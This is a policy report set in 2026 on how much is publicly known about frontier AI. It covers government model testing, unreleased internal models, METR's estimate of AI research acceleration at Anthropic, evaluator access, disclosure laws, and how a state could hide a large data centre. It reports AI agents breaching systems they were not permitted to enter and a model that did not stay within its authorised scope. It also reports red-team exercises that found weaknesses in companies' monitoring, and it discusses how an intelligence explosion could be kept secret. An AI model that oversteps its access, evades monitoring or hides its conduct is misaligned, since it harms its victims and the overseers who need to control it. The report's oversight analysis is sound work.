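Governments can also use secret knowledge in the tests. For example, a tester needs classified answers to judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is correct. CAISI's mandate covers only "unclassified evaluations", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that gives the center's new name. The center must also work with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies. Those departments and agencies presumably run the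 tests that use classified material, and the public can't tell how many.

The center has published much less than it has measured. Its reports on Chinese models cover DeepSeek's 2025 models, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and, with UK AISI, Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 results came out a week after the model's release, and the GLM-5.2 report took a month. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them.

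Since the summer, publication has nearly stopped. In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to explain press reports that publication of CAISI's assessments had been blocked, and to say why the center had removed documents about its agreements with companies (Khanna, 2026). By November the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Later that month it released a draft on testing methods for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.

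Government testers therefore know more than private ones about American models, but the public currently gets little of that knowledge. Their advantage is small on Chinese models and depends on the developer publishing the parameters. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot had published its parameters, and the way the model was hosted limited them to a few cyber tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability relies on ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error is wider than for other models. Alibaba offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an online service, so testers must use the version Alibaba provides, and Alibaba could change the model or block them at any time. A model that a developer keeps for its own use gets no public score unless the developer allows a test and agrees to publish the result.

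## What AI companies keep inside

In early November 2026, Anthropic had three finished but unreleased models, known to outsiders only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that all three are better than any model the public has seen. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human help.) Trackers could not buy access to these models, so the public indexes leave them out.

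### Ways of holding a model back

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organizations. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), it was the first language model that could find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities automatically. Attackers could use the same skill. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for IFP, cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example of using a new model to patch software before attackers have anything similar. METR and CAISI both tested Mythos Preview, so some of its scores are public, but most outsiders could not repeat the tests.

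On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians can confirm them without access to the model. OpenAI said that the results without such proofs could contain errors. The manuscripts are good evidence that the model can sometimes do research mathematics, but they don't give a success rate, which would require knowing how many problems the model failed to solve, how much computation it used and how much people helped.

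The public knows least about GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. By late November, Artificial Analysis was ranking a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers waited at most about two months longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6 Astra.

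### How far ahead internal models run

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, started from the view that AI companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones. That was no longer true of Anthropic in 2026. Its Model 2 finished training by the end of July and was still unreleased on 5 November, so it had been ahead of public models for more than three months. This is probably the Model 2 that Anthropic said its staff "heavily used" in its August risk report. Anthropic considered it a smaller step up from Mythos 5 than Mythos Preview had been from earlier models.

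METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025. At that speed, a 14-week lead equals about six months of progress at the old rate.

These dates are public only because Anthropic allowed METR to publish them. There is no comparable figure for OpenAI, Google or Meta. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on access to all three companies' most capable internal models, but it did not measure how far ahead those models were.

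Companies also have an advantage when they use the same model as everyone else, because they can run far more copies of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who put the difference in computing at about 10,000 times. That is a loose guess, but an individual tester clearly can't run thousands of agents on one problem for weeks.

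### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security.

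To check the 26%, an outsider would need a list of the company's research tasks, records of who did what, and a rule for weighing small tasks against large ones. Suppose a team logs 100 tasks in a month and Claude leads 26 of them. Claude's share is 26% by count, but it might be 5% by hours of work if those tasks were all short. Companies don't have to publish these records, and Fist and colleagues found that the law requires them to disclose very little about how they automate research.

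METR has checked a related claim using Anthropic's internal information. It worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for internal models, training compute data, internal surveys and documents on the models' autonomous research, and let it hold about 15 interviews with key staff. METR may therefore have seen some of the evidence behind the 26%, but readers still can't recalculate the figure.

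METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compares how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

The result is 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so in one year Anthropic made about as much progress as it previously would have in two. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI in research, but is much less sure of this estimate.

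The estimate has risen as newer models entered the data. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more when it released Opus 5.5 in September, and later at 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 because it included unreleased models. Fist and colleagues noted in August, however, that Epoch AI's index showed no recent acceleration. Unreleased models may explain part of this difference. Another part may arise because Epoch's index follows the best model from any company, while METR's trend follows one company, which can improve faster than the frontier while it catches up.

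METR also gives reasons its figure could be wrong. The index uses tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months but has little confidence in that finding.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. If 55% of the work went 12 times as fast and the rest didn't change, the overall pace would only double.

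The public has to take much of this on trust. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

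Anthropic's safety policy calls for stronger protections once research reaches a certain speed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes that threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic's August report put the company below the threshold, with less confidence than before. METR (2026) had already found that an earlier version of this assessment, in Anthropic's February report, did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey.

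METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Days before METR published, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The published numbers can't settle the disagreement, because 1.9 is just under the threshold and the interval extends well above and below it.

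### How long the public waits

The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents got into systems they had no permission to enter, show how slowly news leaves a company.

| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders learned | Route | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached three organizations during tests | From April | 30 July | Anthropic's announcement | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
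| Google's incident | May | September | Google's confirmation | 3 to 5 months |
| Australia's Medicare portal (public health insurance) | 18 June | 10 September | Notice to the Australian government | 12 weeks |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 3 to 5 days, then 8 to 10 days |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the attack. Its announcement was public by 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July. Fist and colleagues cite a Reuters report in which sources said that OpenAI had not noticed for a week. During that week, even a spy among OpenAI's executives would have had nothing to report about the attack.

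The problem may have started before the attack. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, says models in training first got unauthorized access to the internet two months before OpenAI's disclosure. If that is right, the lag before disclosure was about two months instead of ten days.

Anthropic's test environments were supposed to be sealed off, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, so its staff presumably did not know about the breaches during the tests.

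The table covers only incidents that someone discovered, which makes the typical lag look shorter than it is. Companies' monitoring can miss incidents. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. METR's *Updates* reports both exercises and warns that AI systems could start to cover up evidence of their own misbehavior.

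Planned disclosure is slow too. Anthropic's August risk report, published on 14 August, covers the situation on 15 July. The newsletter thezvi (2026) remarked in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

### Could one company hide rapid progress?

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that a company could keep an intelligence explosion secret. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems speed up AI research so much that they surpass people in every important field, perhaps within months. The essayist considers a secret one somewhat unlikely but plausible.

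A company in that position might stay silent because it would gain more from using its best model for research than from selling it. Publicity could also spur competitors to race harder, invite theft by hostile states, or lead its own government to shut the project down or take it over.

Secrecy would also become cheaper. A few senior researchers could direct thousands of AI workers, which can't leave the company and whose every message it can read. The company could use AI to watch employees' computers for signs of whistleblowing and let each team see only its own part of the work. The essayist's middle estimate of the cost is $10 billion to $100 billion, which a company might raise partly by selling weaker models. For comparison, OpenAI raised $40 billion in 2025.

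Critics have pointed to four things that would give such a project away.

Training powerful models may require feedback from many users, which a secret model would not get. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily before its release, so in-house use can provide some of that feedback. Nobody outside the company knows whether that is enough.

Hundreds of employees would know what an AI company was keeping inside. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in a public letter to help build the means to slow automated AI research, saying the companies were close to full automation. But Fist and colleagues point out that the letter gave no specific evidence, and the essayist expects the public to dismiss such warnings as hype. A commenter on the essay thought a whistleblower would need logs or internal correspondence. For now the companies still need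 many people, and Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up its research mainly by assisting its staff.

Satellites can photograph data centers, but companies would build most of them before an intelligence explosion, and the pictures don't show what the chips are doing. In principle, an analyst could estimate how much of a company's computing its customers use and look for a large unexplained remainder. A remainder would be hard to interpret, because companies already use a lot of computing for experiments.

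A company that needs to raise tens of billions of dollars has to tell investors something. This is the best-supported objection so far, as Anthropic's stock-market filing shows.

Evidence from 2026 suggests the public will learn that a company is speeding up, but late and without the details. Anthropic's progress steepened around October 2025. Anthropic published signs of this in June 2026, and METR's independent estimate came in November, 13 months after the change. In the essayist's scenario, the most important part might take only a few months, about as long as three of the four incidents in the table took to become public.

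A similar argument applies to the claim that Chinese developers hold back models stronger than the ones they release. They too might want to deny rivals an advantage, or avoid giving Washington a reason to tighten export controls. But they have less room to do so, because they have far fewer chips than American companies and free models are one of their main ways of winning users. Interconnects estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it. According to hearsay from a commenter on the essay, some Chinese companies prefer to stay a step or two behind because copying is cheaper, which would leave them little to hide.

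Outsiders have fewer ways to check what Chinese companies keep internal. METR's reviews inside companies cover only American developers, and Alibaba keeps the parameters of some of its models private. A large hidden lead is unlikely, but a hidden lead of a month or two would be undetectable because the measured gap between Chinese and American models has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

### Letting evaluators in

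In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. The companies have kept these promises to different degrees.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. These terms are less restrictive than those for the study of research speed, which let Anthropic redact any nonpublic information. It isn't clear whether figures on training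 and compute, which Anthropic considers commercially sensitive, could still be left out of future reports.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than it gives METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrow reviews and needs the company's approval to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* also describes a middle level, where evaluators see less than METR but can publish without approval. The consulting firm Accenture is also an embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. METR funds its own work and raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

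OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November, as described by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

- Apollo Research will place a team of six inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developer. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information formally or Apollo establishes it independently.
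- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company.
- Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four has access to OpenAI's internal chat, and none will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. They still have more access than outsiders had in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post.

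Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the new arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, whose reports depend on interviews.

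Access also creates new places for secrets to leak from. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

### Promises and laws

On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. They promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so companies face no legal penalty for breaking it. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling the accord, which shows how much freedom a company has to decide what counts as an outside evaluation.

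Binding law requires less disclosure about internal models than about products.

| Measure | Status | What it requires for unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | A published safety framework that covers models in internal use; protection for some whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework that covers models in internal use |
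| EU AI Act | Duties for the largest models in force | Little, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market |
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Bill, introduced July 2026 | Confidential risk summaries to the Commerce Department; incident reports within 72 hours |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (US Congress) | Bill, introduced June 2026 | Incident reports, including on models that could greatly speed up AI research |
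| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US Congress) | Bill, introduced May 2025 | Stronger protection for employees who report dangers or security flaws |

Fist and colleagues point out that neither state law would have forced OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act would have required a report within three days, but only to the government. A developer can't report an attack it hasn't noticed, so even a strict deadline would have done little during the week when OpenAI didn't know its agents were involved.

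In January 2024, the US government used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to privately collect information about frontier AI development from companies. That September, it proposed a rule to make this reporting regular, but never adopted it.

Fist and colleagues want companies to voluntarily publish more about research automation, including how far their internal models are ahead of public ones. They would limit legal mandates to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and documents on how models should behave. The public would still see most metrics on research speed only if a company released them or an employee disclosed them. California's whistleblower protections cover employees who reasonably believe that an activity creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. An employee who only wanted to tell the public that research had doubled in speed might not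 qualify.

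## Whether a state could hide a large AI project

An AI company can keep a model secret, but it can hardly hide the data center where it was trained, because the company depends on utilities, suppliers and county offices. A government controls its own land and power grid and can order its suppliers to keep quiet, so it could try to hide the building too. Most public work on whether it would succeed comes from researchers who study how countries could check each other's compliance with a treaty limiting AI. Some of them work for groups that favor such treaties, which gives them a reason to be optimistic about detecting violations, but they are mostly not optimistic about detecting smaller sites.

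### How big the project would be

How hard a cluster is to hide depends largely on how much electricity it uses. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100 equivalents draw about 10 MW, or 1 kW per chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW per chip. Both papers cite the same Nvidia data sheet, so the difference is probably rounding.

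The table below shows how long clusters of H100s would take to do two training runs at 35% of peak speed, the rate DeepSeek achieved. The first run uses about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount used to train Grok 4. The second uses 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold above which a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training.

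| Chips | Power | Visible equipment | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Large power lines, rows of cooling units | 5.5 months | 8 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 4.6 years | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like a hospital's | 46 years | 33 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 460 years | 11 months |

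A state would need about 46,000 H100s and 60 MW of power to match Grok 4's training within a year, but it could break the draft treaty in 11 months with just a container of chips.

These sizes shrink with time. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, and that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before. If both trends held for two years, a project that needs 130 MW today could produce an equally capable model in the same time with less than 6 MW. The model would be two years behind the frontier by then, but that might be enough for a state that wanted one particular ability.

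### Five hiding places

A large AI project leaves some traces wherever its chips are. The site draws power and gives off heat. Someone must order chips, transformers and cooling equipment, and Scher and Thiergart expect those purchases to leave a money trail. They also suggest tracking the hundreds to thousands of people who know how to build frontier AI or advanced chips, since a secret project would need some of them.

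Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) say in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a factory or warehouse is the easiest disguise. Equipment arrives in ordinary shipments, staff come and go as they would at any plant, and building work attracts little attention. The power supply is harder to hide, because a site that uses as much electricity as a small city needs transmission lines, and even public satellite images show the lines that run to aluminum smelters and desalination plants. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors visit every aluminum smelter to make sure nobody has secretly converted one. A converted smelter would also stop shipping aluminum, which trade records might reveal.

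An underground site hides the building while still letting technicians reach and repair the machines. The state could pass off the digging as mining or civil engineering. Intelligence agencies have ways of detecting underground construction, but Scher and Thiergart warn that these may not distinguish a data center from anything else underground. The state could also bury the power lines. Scher and colleagues think that would take a long time and that the trenches would be visible to satellites, so they doubt that any large data center runs on buried lines today. A generator on the site would remove the need for outside power lines. The reactors in American warships produce from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state with a nuclear navy already knows how to build a compact power plant of about the right size.

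Teague and colleagues studied underwater sites in the most detail. They calculate that a cluster of 100,000 H100e would need 150 to 200 MW and 75 to 100 sealed pods on the seabed, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Existing projects are tiny by comparison. A partly submerged data center off Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026. To find out whether satellites would notice the heat, they estimate how much the cluster would warm the water flowing past it:

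temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × cluster width × mixing depth)

If a data center released 200 MW of heat into the sea, spread over a width of 100 meters and mixed to a depth of 10 meters, a current of 0.17 meters per second would keep the temperature rise to 0.3 °C, which is within the sea's natural variation. Coastal currents are usually faster than that. In a calm lake, 150 MW would warm the water by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, so a lake would be a poor place to hide a data center.

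The pods' transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but a listening buoy would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometers to detect it, which is usually inside the territorial waters of the state hiding the project. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies. The US Navy's seabed microphones can detect quiet sources hundreds of kilometers away, but they depend on a deep-water sound channel that shallow coasts don't have.

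Construction and repairs would reveal the project more readily. Perhaps 20 to 30 shipyards could make the pods, and a similar number of ships can lay the power cables, so satellites could watch them all. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 H100s, had an interruption about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour, and many would require someone to unplug or clean a part by hand. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely choose a disguised building or an underground site.

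A state could also split the cluster. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 sites of 5,000 chips, with each site drawing about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes. Google has already trained Gemini models across several data centers, and a state could afford to pay 30% more for a training run if that kept it secret. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide each site, provided it had the chips. But it would have to hide all 20, and if observers had a 10% chance of finding each site, independently of the others, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. The sites would also have to exchange model updates over long-distance links, where eavesdroppers might notice the traffic even if they couldn't read it.

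A military compound keeps out inspectors and reporters and provides an innocent reason for having guards. Scher and colleagues name military facilities as places where states may be unable to gather intelligence on rivals. But the site still needs as much power and cooling, and satellites can still see it.

### What each kind of sensor can do

Optical images can reveal data centers down to about 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten write that cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and that a 10 MW cluster fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building is suspicious. The share is 43% among larger buildings, so towers there are much weaker evidence. The researcher Joshua Clymer's program for recognizing data centers found every site above 10 MW in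 its sample but missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10 MW limit rests on this one analysis and that a more determined search might find smaller sites.

Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, including from the side, but they show only the outside of a building, and the state can close its airspace.

Thermal images can show that a building is in operation. Scher and Thiergart expect a data center to stay within a narrow temperature range day and night because its chips run constantly. Other businesses that run around the clock, such as cold-storage warehouses, could look similar.

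**Grid analysis** looks for the same steadiness in electricity records. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data center's load is nearly flat. Chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have flat loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, the largest up to 500 MW. The method also needs the utility's cooperation, which a state hiding a cluster would not allow, and a site that generates its own power doesn't appear in the utility's records.

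Network monitoring is a weak way to detect a training run confined to a single site. The run's distinctive traffic passes between chips inside the building. External traffic, such as downloads of data and software, is modest and irregular, and the operator can eliminate it by disconnecting the cluster from the internet.

**Acoustic, seismic and electromagnetic sensors** pick up the noise and vibration of cooling equipment and the emissions of computers. They have to be close to the building, so they help only once a site is already suspected. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing a US intelligence community primer, describe them as a way to confirm a site, not to find one. They are most useful for underground facilities, which cameras can't see, but the operators of those facilities can dampen the vibrations.

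*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, treats finding hidden data centers as a separate task from checking declared ones. It lists national intelligence among its main methods, but describes the effectiveness of intelligence as "unclear", and it classes satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that agencies may have abilities that open research doesn't reflect. IFP recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's cooperation, which suggests that it considers their current methods inadequate.

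### A search among a thousand sites

Even a good sensor produces many false alarms when nearly every site is innocent. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate sites and one of them is a hidden cluster. A test flags 95% of hidden clusters and 5% of ordinary sites. It will probably flag the hidden cluster, but it will also flag about 50 ordinary sites, so any one flagged site has only about a 2% chance of being the right one. Further tests with the same accuracy shorten the list quickly, as long as their errors are independent:

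| Tests that all flag the site | Ordinary sites left, on average | Chance that the hidden cluster is still on the list | Chance that a listed site is the hidden cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 999 | 100% | 0.1% |
| One | 50 | 95% | 2% |
| Two | 2.5 | 90% | 27% |
| Three | 0.1 | 86% | 87% |

After two tests, about three sites remain. Acoustic and seismic sensors then become practical, because an agency can place equipment near three buildings but not near a thousand.

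Requiring three flags leaves a one-in-seven chance of missing the hidden cluster. The 87% figure assumes that a hidden cluster exists. If the initial chance that one exists is only 10%, a site with three flags has about a 41% chance of being the cluster.

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Koopmanschap and Barten treat pictures of cooling equipment and records of power use as independent, but both depend on how much electricity a site consumes, and a chemical plant could be flagged by both. If the second test also flagged half of the ordinary sites flagged by the first, 25 would remain instead of 2.5, and the chance that a site flagged twice was hiding a large AI project would be 3.5% instead of 27%. Pictures of cooling equipment are therefore more useful combined with records of chip deliveries than with records of power use.

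### Too many buildings, too few chips

The assumption of 1,000 candidates is based on the size of the industry. A 2023 study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimated, with 70% confidence, that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide drew more than 10 MW. The true number is probably higher, because the count left out many companies' private data centers and Chinese facilities, and builders have added many large sites since. The count also covers only buildings that their owners call data centers, so it would miss a cluster disguised as a factory. There are even more candidates for smaller clusters, since between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers draw more than 1 MW. With 10,000 candidates, three flags would give a probability of 41% instead of 87%.

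Disguise also makes the tests less reliable. If it cut each test's chance of flagging a hidden cluster from 95% to 30%, all three tests would flag the cluster less than 3% of the time, and a site flagged by all three would have only an 18% chance of being the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100e are mostly detectable when they aren't hidden, but that nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

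The supply of chips limits what a state could hide. Using Epoch AI's figures, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips in the world, of which outsiders can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough and generous upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, because it assumes that a single owner has all the missing chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than data centers because fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones.

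An investigator with government powers could do better. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about a proposed deal between the United States and China to control AI chips, reports an estimate by the forecasting group AI Futures that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, partly through the customer records of Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. If the world has the equivalent of about 40 million Nvidia H100 chips, the remaining 1.5% would be equivalent to 600,000, more than half the computing power of Colossus 2.

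These limits constrain a country that imports its chips more than one that makes them. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in the year before Z.ai's reported 1 GW center. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e would need about 130,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, or 16% of that total, and diverting them would leave no trace in a foreign company's accounts. But at the efficiency Epoch AI estimates for Horinger, the cluster would need about 200 MW, 50% more than one built with H100s, which would make it easier to find.

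### Claims about particular places

A suspicious-looking site proves little, as Beijing's new military complex shows. The Financial Times reported that the complex covers about 1,500 acres in the southwest of the city, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggests that it could hide a data center campus for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at any intellectual task. This is his personal opinion, based on the site's security, its room to expand and a nearby lake that could supply cooling and partly mask the heat.

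The complex is probably a command center, which would also have guards, tunnels and plenty of land. These features fit both explanations equally well, so they don't favor either. The lake may even count against an AI project, because the calculation by Teague and colleagues suggests that a large cluster would warm calm water noticeably.

Useful evidence would be something a data center needs and a command center doesn't, such as a 100 MW substation or a large cooling plant. In what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review, Webster found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there. Suppose a careful search would find such equipment 80% of the time if the site held a large AI data center, and something similar 5% of the time if it didn't. Finding nothing would then lower a 10% probability of a data center to about 2%.

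Webster adds that China's leaders would conceal the evidence if they were committed to a secret program. They would certainly try, but if a lack of evidence counts as a sign of concealment, no picture could disprove the theory.

Z.ai's reported 1 GW data center, at an undisclosed location, is a better test of detection. Its power supply should be nearly eight times what 100,000 H100s need. If analysts find it from images alone, that would be good evidence they could find a hidden site of the same size. If they don't, either the report was exaggerated or large sites are easier to miss than the verification papers assume.

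### How long the secret would last

Those papers estimate how large a site can be before observers notice it, but not how many months it would stay hidden. Besides leaks by employees, discovery by foreign intelligence agencies would shorten that time. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* describes a common objection to the idea of a government project, which is that these agencies, particularly China's, would probably find out about a secret American one. The essay doesn't give a number of months.

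A rough calculation is still possible, because the project has to stay secret until the training is finished. At Horinger, about 20 months passed between the start of land clearing and the first image of a building with its fans running. Adding 5.5 months for a run the size of Grok 4's on 100,000 H100s gives about 25 months. The chance of getting that far depends on how likely observers are to discover the site in any given month:

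- At 1% a month, the project has a 78% chance of finishing in secret.
- At 5% a month, it has a 28% chance.
- At 10% a month, it has a 7% chance.

Nobody outside government knows the realistic monthly risk of detection, which would change over time. A site at sea is most at risk during construction, and a disguised factory becomes easier to notice once it starts drawing power. A state that moved chips into an existing building with enough power could skip most of the construction. If the risk of detection were 5% a month, it would have about a 75% chance of finishing a 5.5-month run before anyone found it.

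## What spies and intercepts could add, and their limits

Besides hidden data centers, an intelligence agency might look for contracts, computer logs and private conversations, which contain much of what public trackers miss. It can get these by recruiting people, intercepting messages or breaking into computers. In the United States, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) does most of the recruiting abroad, and the National Security Agency (NSA) does most of the interception and hacking.

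### Five gaps in the public record

An agency trying to count the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would probably do better to collect from the renters than from the many cloud companies, because each renter must keep a record of every cluster it pays for. Fist and colleagues want US agencies to target the computer systems of Chinese AI developers and the companies that provide their IT services. Access to one large renter's accounts could show the location, number and type of the chips in all its leases.

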